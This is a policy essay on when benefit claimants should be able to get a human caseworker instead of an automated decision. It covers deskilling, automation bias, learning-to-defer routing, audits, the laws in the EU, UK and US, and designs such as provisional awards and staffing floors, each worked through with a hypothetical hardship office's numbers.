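Reviewers may get worse at judging claims if a machine decides most of them. The effect depends on which claims remain and how many staff share them. Suppose ten caseworkers used to decide 1,000 claims, about 100 of them hard, so each saw about 10 hard claims. The machine now leaves 75 claims, 30 of them hard. A single caseworker who decides all 75 gets more practice with hard claims than before, but if all ten stay, they see only three each.

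New staff could suffer more, because they normally learn what an ordinary file looks like from easy claims. A trainee for whom 40% of files are hard may struggle to tell what is unusual. And if nobody with a hard claim can wait for a caseworker, even experienced staff stop seeing such claims.

The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. But the study compared two three-month periods and was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

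A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped.

The Norwegian result for experienced doctors doesn't rule out deskilling, because its range of uncertainty includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also hadn't found more growths while using the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

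Experiments outside medicine give more reason for concern. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. Those who had used AI for tasks such as maths and reading comprehension later did worse without it and gave up more often. Persistence matters for hard claims, where a caseworker may have to make a third phone call. But the experiments were short and did not study people who had done a job for years.

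Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than caseworkers. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), aviation research shows that pilots mostly keep their manual skills but get worse at diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. A caseworker needs similar skills to work out why two documents conflict.

Most of this research concerns people who work with a machine's help. Caseworkers at the hardship office face a different risk. They work without that help but may lose the cases they would have learned from. Deskilling is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that self-selected cases distort error rates.

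### Cases that change the rules

Some cases matter because they expose a bad rule. Fiss (1984) argued in *Against Settlement* that when parties settle, "society gets less than what appears". In his view, courts exist to interpret the law as well as to end disputes, but they have to wait for people to bring them cases, so a settlement can deprive them of the chance to say what the law means.

Fiss also thought that poor plaintiffs often settle because they need the money at once, even when they know they would get more by waiting. The 70 people at the hardship office who know their claims are hard but can't wait are in much the same position. If a rule mainly harms people without savings, they may be the least likely to bring it to a human reviewer's attention.

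Suppose the fund's rules count all savings in a claimant's name, and five of the 1,000 claimants have a joint account they can't draw on. The machine refuses all five. If each has a 30% chance of choosing a caseworker, like other people with hard claims in the example, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. The caseworker who reviews that claim can ask whether the rule makes sense, and changing it would help all five and later claimants in the same position.

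A random sample of 75 claims would have only about a 32% chance of including at least one of the five. Self-selected cases can therefore be better than a random audit for discovering a problem, although they are worse for measuring how common it is. They lose this advantage if the wait leads everyone with a hard claim to choose the automated decision, because no caseworker would then see the problem.

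Appeals give reviewers another chance to see wrongful refusals. If five claimants were wrongly refused and each had an 11.5% chance of appealing, the rate for Medicare Advantage denials, the chance of at least one appeal would be about 46%. But a caseworker's decision doesn't bind anyone else the way a court's can. If five caseworkers each make an exception without reporting it, the automated system will keep refusing similar claims.

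Fiss doubted that courts could sort cases by importance, because importance often depends on things other than a case's subject, such as the parties' wealth or the need for a ruling. An office that sent only the important cases to humans and automated the rest could have the same problem, since a claim for £800 doesn't look like one that will expose a bad rule. An office could search its data for groups with unusually high refusal rates, which might reveal the joint accounts, but someone would still have to find out whether those refusals were wrong.

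A claimant shouldn't have to wait so that future claimants can benefit. Fiss didn't want to force people to litigate, and it would be even less reasonable to make someone risk eviction so that a caseworker could learn from their file. The office can pay that person tomorrow and study the claim afterwards.

### Whether human reviewers are good enough

A more basic objection is that people may be poor at overseeing machines. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and argued that the vast majority of research contradicts the documents' assumptions about what reviewers can do. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake and often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to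 more people being detained.

Green concluded that requiring human oversight can make a bad system look safe. This is a strong objection to relying on a reviewer's signature, and some later work supports it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

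Other recent evidence is less discouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine of the studies it collected found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer, while four did not. Many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check carefully. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker effects or none. *Man and machine* (2026) reviewed research on judges and found no sign so far that they rely too heavily on risk scores.

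However, a reviewer who ignores a machine can still decide badly. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which risk scores didn't make judges' bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so we can infer little about current ones from that comparison.

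The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. This fits Worledge and colleagues' finding that law students became more accurate when the AI's recommendations cited the court file. The office therefore has considerable influence over how reliable its reviewers are.

Most of these studies also concern people who see a machine's answer before they decide. A caseworker at the hardship office reads the file without seeing one, so automation bias can't affect the decision. It can affect appeals and audits, which is a good reason to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has reached a conclusion.

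A machine may also become better than people at hard cases. If the hardship office's machine got only 5% of hard claims wrong, it would match the caseworkers on those and still beat them on easy ones. It would make 23 errors in 1,000 claims, compared with the caseworkers' 50, so waiting for a caseworker would not get people a more accurate decision. A capable model might reach that error rate partly by asking better questions, such as whether the claimant can withdraw money from the joint account.

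If the machine became accurate enough on hard claims, the office would have much less need for humans to correct individual decisions. It would still have to check that accuracy, and the average across all claims wouldn't be enough to show it. An audit of 270 claims would include about 20 hard ones. We would expect six errors on those at a 30% error rate and one at 5%, so the audit could suggest a large improvement but couldn't distinguish a 5% error rate from 10%.

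### When the machine is confidently wrong

Instead of relying on claimants to ask for a human, a system can refer cases it is unsure about. Researchers call this learning to defer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach through work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, in which the system takes account of how well the human performs as well as the machine. In its simplest form, it refers a case if

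machine's estimated chance of error > human's estimated chance of error + cost of referral

Leaving aside the time and money referral takes, a claim with visibly irregular income goes to a caseworker if the estimated error rate is 30% for the machine and 5% for the caseworker. An ordinary claim, for which the machine's estimated error rate is 2%, stays with the machine. This approach works very well for people who can't tell that their claims are hard, and it doesn't depend on how much they trust software.

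Referring claims based on the machine's estimated chance of error fails when the estimate is low but the decision is wrong. The claimant with the joint account has a file that looks just like an easy one, so the machine estimates a 2% chance of error and doesn't refer the claim. Lowering the threshold for referral wouldn't help much, because the office would also have to refer all the easy claims that look similar.

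In the routing example from automated claims handling, the software sends 140 claims to caseworkers and makes about 31 errors on the 860 it keeps, 15 of them on hard claims it failed to recognise. The caseworkers would see plenty of hard claims that the software had referred and none that it had missed, so they might conclude that it was good at spotting difficulty.

A second AI that reads the same file has a similar limitation. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a language model that checks American food-benefit decisions before payment. The simulation assumes that the model can catch some errors, such as data-entry mistakes, but not every kind, because it can compare a decision only with the information in the file.

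The system also needs an estimate of how well human reviewers perform. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most such systems treat a person's reliability as fixed, although people get tired and their performance changes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts who are already busy and whose feedback arrives late and only for the cases they receive. At the hardship office, referring 140 claims instead of 75 would lengthen the queue, and the only feedback on the machine's accuracy would come from claims it had already flagged as doubtful.

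*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining referral with a random audit. An expert reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and spot-checks a random share of the rest. If 5% are spot-checked, each error found this way counts as 20, because it stands for about 19 others that nobody checked. The system then adjusts the threshold to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target.

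In their simplest method, the gap between the actual share and the target is at most

(1 ÷ step size + 1 ÷ spot-check rate) ÷ expected number of errors

where the step size controls how quickly the threshold moves. With a step size of 0.1, a spot-check rate of 5% and 1,000 errors, the gap is at most 3 percentage points. If the office cuts spot checks to 0.5%, the limit rises to 21 points, and as the rate approaches zero the guarantee disappears. The result holds even if the machine's confidence scores are poor, but it assumes that the expert corrects every error they review.

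The hardship office's machine would make only 48 errors if it decided all 1,000 claims, far too few for this guarantee to mean much. Spot checks would still help. Checking 5% of the 860 claims the machine kept would take 43 reviews and find one or two errors each round. After 20 rounds, the office would have found about 31 errors, roughly half of them on hard claims that the machine had been confident about.

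## Rules and designs that would keep the human route a real option

Keeping human review fast costs money that an office could spend on claimants instead, so we should ask whether people need a right to human review before we ask how to protect it.

### Should people have a right to a human decision?

Huq considered four reasons for a general right to a human decision: that people decide more accurately than machines, that those affected need to take part and hear reasons, that the state should treat each person as an individual, and that machine decisions can harm society more widely. Huq concluded that none of them justifies such a right, and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

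Huq gives an example on each side. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, missed out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one person took the trouble to investigate. Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and replaced a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes with people who were right far less often.

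The legal scholar Cary Coglianese largely agrees with Huq. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that people should get the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Offices where humans decide can be cold and take years, and people may one day demand the right to have a machine decide instead. The 900 people with easy claims at the hardship office would already have good reason to demand that right.

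In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that lawmakers tend to require a human whenever the stakes are high, without checking whether people do the job better. Lobel wants them to compare humans and machines on accuracy, speed, how many people each can serve, how easily others can trace their failures and how quickly they improve. Where the machine does better, Lobel argues, people should be able to demand it, and officials should sometimes have a duty to use it. Aviation already has a similar rule, which lets airliners fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot.

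This is a fair criticism of any law that requires a human signature whether or not it improves the decision. But a decision also has to be better for the person it affects. The hardship office's machine is slightly more accurate overall than its caseworkers, so a duty to use whichever makes fewer mistakes would end caseworker review. People with hard claims would then lose their only way of cutting a 30% risk of error to 5%. The comparison with autopilot is also strained, because an altimeter measures what matters for keeping two aircraft apart vertically, while a claim form can leave out the fact that decides the claim.

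Calibration has a similar weakness. In the narrow sense, a machine is well calibrated if it is wrong on about 2% of the claims to which it assigns a 2% chance of error. Suppose it assigns that chance to 900 claims and gets 18 wrong. Its estimate is exactly right, even if those 18 include the claims of all five people with joint accounts they can't use. Huq also wants machine decisions to respect due process, privacy and equality. But a test for equal treatment might miss these five people too, because the office has no record of what they have in common.

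*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) gives the best reason for letting people reach a human reviewer. A rule drawn from data can work well in general and still be wrong for a particular person. Letting that person contest the decision gives them some control over it and helps others find out where the rule fails, and the office can still use the rule for everyone else.

Better explanations of automated decisions wouldn't be enough. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) points out that explaining how a system reached a decision doesn't show whether it followed the relevant rules. A claimant who learns that their £3,000 in savings was too much still needs someone with the authority to decide whether money they can't withdraw should count.

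Some also defend human review on grounds of dignity. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) asks developers to establish, before a project goes ahead, whether people who feel that the system threatens their dignity can switch to a human, and to reconsider the project if they can't. But Huq, quoted by Coglianese, notes that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine your flaws, and that an impersonal machine may be easier to face. Claimants will differ on this, so dignity is a better argument for offering a choice than for assigning everyone a human reviewer.

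The critics seem right that there is no good case for giving everyone a human decision. But there is a strong case for letting people put a fact the machine hasn't considered to a person who can change the result, soon enough for the change to matter. Huq and Coglianese could accept this by their own standards, because caseworkers make better decisions than the machine on hard claims. If audits found that the machine had become as accurate as caseworkers on those claims, the case would be much weaker and would rest mainly on dignity and on having someone to answer for the decision.

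### What the laws require

People design and run automated systems, so it is hard to say where a machine's decision ends and a human's begins. Huq therefore thinks a right to a human decision is mostly about when a person gets involved. The main rules differ on when that should happen.

| Rules | Can people have a human instead? | Can they have a human afterwards? | Status in early December 2026 |
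|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, unless a contract, a law or consent allows the machine | Yes, if the machine relied on a contract or consent | In force, with changes under discussion |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not in general | Yes | In force |
| California | Yes, unless the business offers an appeal or another exception applies | If the business chooses to offer this instead | Applies from January 1, 2027 |
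| Colorado | No | Yes | Applies from January 1, 2027 |
| US federal agency guidance | No | Where appropriate | Issued in April 2025 |
| 2022 White House Blueprint | Where appropriate | Yes | Never binding |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's rule, Article 22, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, the change could have made it easier to justify automated decisions under contracts, but it was no longer in an early compromise text.

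The idea seems to have survived in a weaker form in a recital of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position. The recital appears to let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then automate its loan decisions without asking for consent. Applicants could still ask for a human after a refusal, but the bank wouldn't have to offer them one at the start.

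Member states settled their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but talks can't begin until Parliament has a position too. In late November, Duball (2026) reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that the responsible commissioner hoped Parliament would have its position in the first quarter of 2027. A parliamentary adviser expected the work to run past February. Article 22 stays as it is until the institutions agree.

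In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the GDPR with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations no longer need to meet one of the GDPR's three exceptions to make most automated decisions, but they must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Most people in Britain can therefore get human review after an automated decision but can't insist on it beforehand.

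The GDPR and its British version set the clearest time limit in any of these rules, giving organisations a month to handle an appeal, which they can extend to three for complex requests. Hard claims are the most likely to qualify for the extension, so the people who most need a human may wait longest. The limit also applies only to requests made under these laws, so it doesn't cover the wait for a caseworker when a claimant opts out of the automated decision at the start.

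California's rules come closest to regulating the choice itself. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that before a business uses an automated system, it must tell people that they can opt out, how the decision would be made if they did, and that retaliation is prohibited. A business that deliberately delayed decisions for people who opted out would probably be retaliating, but this is less clear if the delay came from having too few staff. The notice would be a natural place to state the expected wait.

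This protection has large gaps. A business can offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. Employers don't have to offer either if they use a tool only to assess candidates' ability to do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The rules also don't cover insurance, public benefits or businesses below certain size thresholds.

In May 2026 Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect, and replaced it with a narrower law, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law covers insurance and public benefits and has no size threshold. People who get an adverse decision can have it explained, correct the data behind it and ask for human review. A bank, for example, must show customers all the data its AI used to refuse them a loan (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

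The right to correct data wouldn't help the claimant with the joint account, because the £3,000 balance is accurate. This person needs the human review, so a lot depends on how the state defines that review and how quickly it has to happen.

Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft in late October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months after publication before the rules apply, or a staged start (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, so an office that is merely slow is unlikely to be an early priority.

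The White House Blueprint of 2022 went furthest in addressing waiting times. It asked that people be able to opt out conveniently and without disadvantage. It also asked organisations to staff human review well enough to keep it timely, and to publish average and maximum waits and figures on who chooses human review. Where a system could do immediate harm, for instance by withholding wages, it asked that human help be available at once or, if possible, before the harm occurs.

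The Blueprint was never binding, but in 2024 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that made parts of it binding on federal agencies. Agencies had to let people opt out of some AI decisions where practicable. In April 2025, under President Trump, the office replaced that guidance with a memo, M-25-21, that dropped the general opt-out. Agencies that use AI for high-impact decisions must still offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

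Britain and the US government have both moved from opt-outs towards appeals, and the EU may follow for contracts. This isn't necessarily bad for claimants, since appeals delay only people who object to the result, but it makes the speed of the appeal much more important.

### A maximum wait and a staffing floor

Suppose a new law gives the hardship office's caseworkers at most 15 days to decide each claim. In the simple queue, about 5% of cases take more than three times the average, so the office would have to cut the average to five days to decide 95% of claims within 15.

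If the 75 claims that now go to caseworkers arrive over 250 days, caseworkers receive 0.3 a day. With claims taking 30 days on average, the caseworkers can decide about 0.33 a day. Reducing the average to five days would require capacity for 0.5 a day, or 50% more.

The shorter wait would also attract the 70 people with hard claims who were put off by a month's wait. Waiting four extra days would cost them £32, far less than the £200 that a caseworker's review is worth. Their claims would raise arrivals to 0.58 a day, and the office would need capacity for 0.78 a day, more than twice what it has now.

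That is a lot for a small office. The extra capacity would be enough for about 112 decisions over the 250 days, and the caseworkers would prevent 17.5 more errors. At £800 per error, that is worth £14,000 to claimants, or about £125 for each decision the extra capacity could handle. This would be good value if a claim takes a caseworker two hours, but poor value if it takes a week.

A maximum wait can also lead managers to meet the deadline in ways that hurt applicants. A caseworker can meet any deadline by reading less of the file, as the Los Angeles court staff had to when they had four minutes per case. And a manager who can stop the clock whenever a document is missing may report short waits while people with badly presented claims wait for months. The limit should therefore run from the day of the application, with a separate check on the quality of decisions.

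The other weakness is that a breach becomes apparent only after people have waited too long, and hiring and training new caseworkers can take months. A staffing floor would stop managers from making the cuts. Suppose the office must keep enough caseworkers to decide 0.5 claims a day. If requests for a human fall from 0.3 a day to 0.2, the average time to a decision drops from five days to about three. Without the floor, managers could cut staff to match the lower demand, and the average time would rise.

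The obvious drawback is that idle time would rise from 40% to 60%. An office could use much of that time for audits. At 0.3 requests a day, the caseworkers have time to review another 50 claims over the 250 days, slightly more than they would need to spot-check 5% of the machine's 925 decisions.

A floor does not help when demand grows. If requests reached 0.5 a day, the same staff would keep falling further behind. The office therefore needs the floor when people leave the human route and the maximum wait when they return.

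### Paying first and reviewing later

Even an average wait of five days is too long for someone with rent due on Friday. A provisional award would avoid that wait in most cases. The automated system would decide every claim within a day, and the office would pay approved claims immediately. A caseworker would still review the claim of anyone who asked for one, and could increase the award but not reduce it.

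BP's Quick Pay was fast in the same way, but claimants had to sign away any right to more money. With a provisional award, claimants keep that right, so they don't have to guess in advance whether their claim is hard.

Suppose someone with a valid hard claim loses £8 for each day without the money, and caseworkers at the office still take 30 days. If the machine alone decides, the claimant has a 30% chance of losing £800. If a caseworker alone decides, that chance falls to 5%, but the claimant is certain to lose £232 by waiting. With a provisional award, the claimant has a 70% chance of getting the money tomorrow. They wait only if the machine refuses the claim, and lose the £800 only if the caseworker then wrongly refuses it too.

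| What the office offers | Chance of a wrong refusal in the end | Average cost of waiting | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 30% | £0 | £240 |
| Caseworker only | 5% | £232 | £272 |
| Provisional award, then a caseworker | 1.5% | £70 | £82 |

The provisional award cuts this claimant's average loss by about two-thirds without speeding up the caseworkers. All 70 people who couldn't afford to wait would now do better to ask for a caseworker. If the automated decision is a refusal, a 95% chance of £800 is worth £760, so waiting 29 more days makes sense unless each extra day costs them more than about £26.

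The 1.5% is probably too low. It was calculated as if the caseworker's mistakes were unrelated to the machine's, but both may miss a fact that isn't in the file. If the caseworker can see that the machine refused the claim, automation bias could raise the figure further, so the office should hide the machine's decision from the caseworker.

Of every 100 people with valid hard claims, the machine would wrongly refuse 30. They would still wait as long as they do now, at a cost of £232 each, and some could lose their homes. They need an interim payment while the caseworker decides.

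Interim payments are expensive because the office can't tell who has been wrongly refused. Suppose the machine refuses 200 of the 1,000 claims, 48 of them wrongly, and everyone it refuses asks for a caseworker and receives £200 in the meantime. Paying the 48 adds almost nothing to the bill, because the office deducts the £200 from the £800 each of them eventually gets. The other 152 receive a total of £30,400 they weren't entitled to, or about £633 for each person wrongly refused.

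The office could ask the 152 to repay it, but few could easily do so, and the risk of a debt would deter some people with valid claims. A better way to limit the cost is to make interim payments only when the review takes more than five days. If the average is five days, about 37% of reviews take longer than that, and the cost falls to about £11,000. This would also give the office a financial reason to keep reviews quick.

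Barring the caseworker from reducing an award also has a drawback, because it gives an invalid claim two chances to succeed. If the machine wrongly approves 30% of invalid hard claims and the caseworker 5%, about a third would succeed, compared with 5% if only a caseworker decided. That seems acceptable for an £800 payment, with an exception for fraud, but it would not be for a licence to drive a lorry. The rule wouldn't work for hiring, since an employer can't provisionally hire one applicant and then give the same post to another.

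Without a guarantee that the caseworker can't cut the award, asking for human review would be risky. If the machine offered £500 to someone who should get £800, a cautious claimant might take the £500. With the guarantee, claimants risk no money by asking, so nearly everyone might ask where amounts vary. To limit requests, the office could require people to say briefly what they think the machine got wrong.

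This arrangement does little for someone who objects to having a machine judge their claim, because the automated decision still comes first. They would need a separate way to refuse automated decisions altogether, and would have to wait for a human reviewer.

### Sending hard cases to a person

All these designs depend on people asking for a caseworker. Routing also helps people who don't know their claims are hard. Suppose claimants can choose, and software also flags half of the remaining hard claims as hard, along with a tenth of the easy ones, wrongly. The office would make about 36 errors, compared with 42 from choice alone and 38 from routing alone. The caseworkers would have about 196 claims instead of 75.

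Routing has a serious drawback if caseworkers take 30 days. About 35 of the people it sends for review had chosen the automated decision because they couldn't afford to wait. Each gains £200 from the review but loses £232 by waiting, so the office has overruled a sensible choice and left each person £32 worse off. For someone facing eviction, the loss could be far greater.

A provisional award lets people choose human review without delaying an approval. If the machine approves a claim routed to human review, the office pays at once, and a caseworker looks only at the claims the machine refuses.

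The office could go further and send every refusal to a caseworker, as the humanitarian-aid model AllotNet does. It would no longer have to recognise hard claims, which software does badly when a fact is missing. Of the 48 people the machine wrongly refused, the caseworkers would wrongly refuse two or three again, and they would wrongly pay about eight of the other 152. That makes about 10 errors, compared with 23 under perfect sorting. This count assumes that all of the machine's mistakes are refusals, because caseworkers would never see a claim it wrongly approved.

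To review 200 refusals in an average of five days, the office would need capacity for one claim a day, three times what it has now. To have caseworkers decide all 1,000 claims that quickly, it would need capacity for 4.2 a day. The office could therefore give everyone it refuses a human decision with about a quarter of the caseworkers it would need without a machine. This is probably the best of the designs for a benefits office where most claims are valid.

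Requiring human review of every rejection would be a poor choice for an employer that rejects 95% of applicants, because people would have to review nearly every application. The rule also works only if reviewers actually examine each case. Cigna's doctors signed every PXDX denial, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

### Audits and hidden requests

When human reviews have a maximum wait, caseworkers may meet the deadline by confirming the machine's refusals without reading the files. Random audits can detect this if they cover the caseworkers' decisions as well as the machine's. Finding that caseworkers confirm nearly every wrong refusal would show that they aren't reading the files. A maximum wait without such audits could easily do more harm than good.

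Audits do very little for individual claimants. A 5% spot check of the machine's 925 decisions would find about two of its 38 errors. The office should pay those two people, but the other 36 benefit only if someone uses the results to fix the cause. Auditors can learn more if they also have the figures that the White House Blueprint recommended organisations publish. It would help to add the number of people who took the machine's decision but would have chosen a caseworker if there had been no wait. The Blueprint didn't mention this number, but the office could get it with one question on the form.

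The cheapest of these measures is to hide people's requests for human review from the person who decides their case, so that nobody can hold the request against them. This is harder in a benefits office, where caseworkers who handle only these requests will know that every claimant made one.

The office can avoid this by giving caseworkers the 75 requested claims in the same pile as the routed ones and a random 5% of the rest. Only about a third of the pile then comes from people who asked for human review, and a caseworker can't tell why a particular file is there. The office should also explain this on the form, because people may not ask for human review if they expect the request to count against them.
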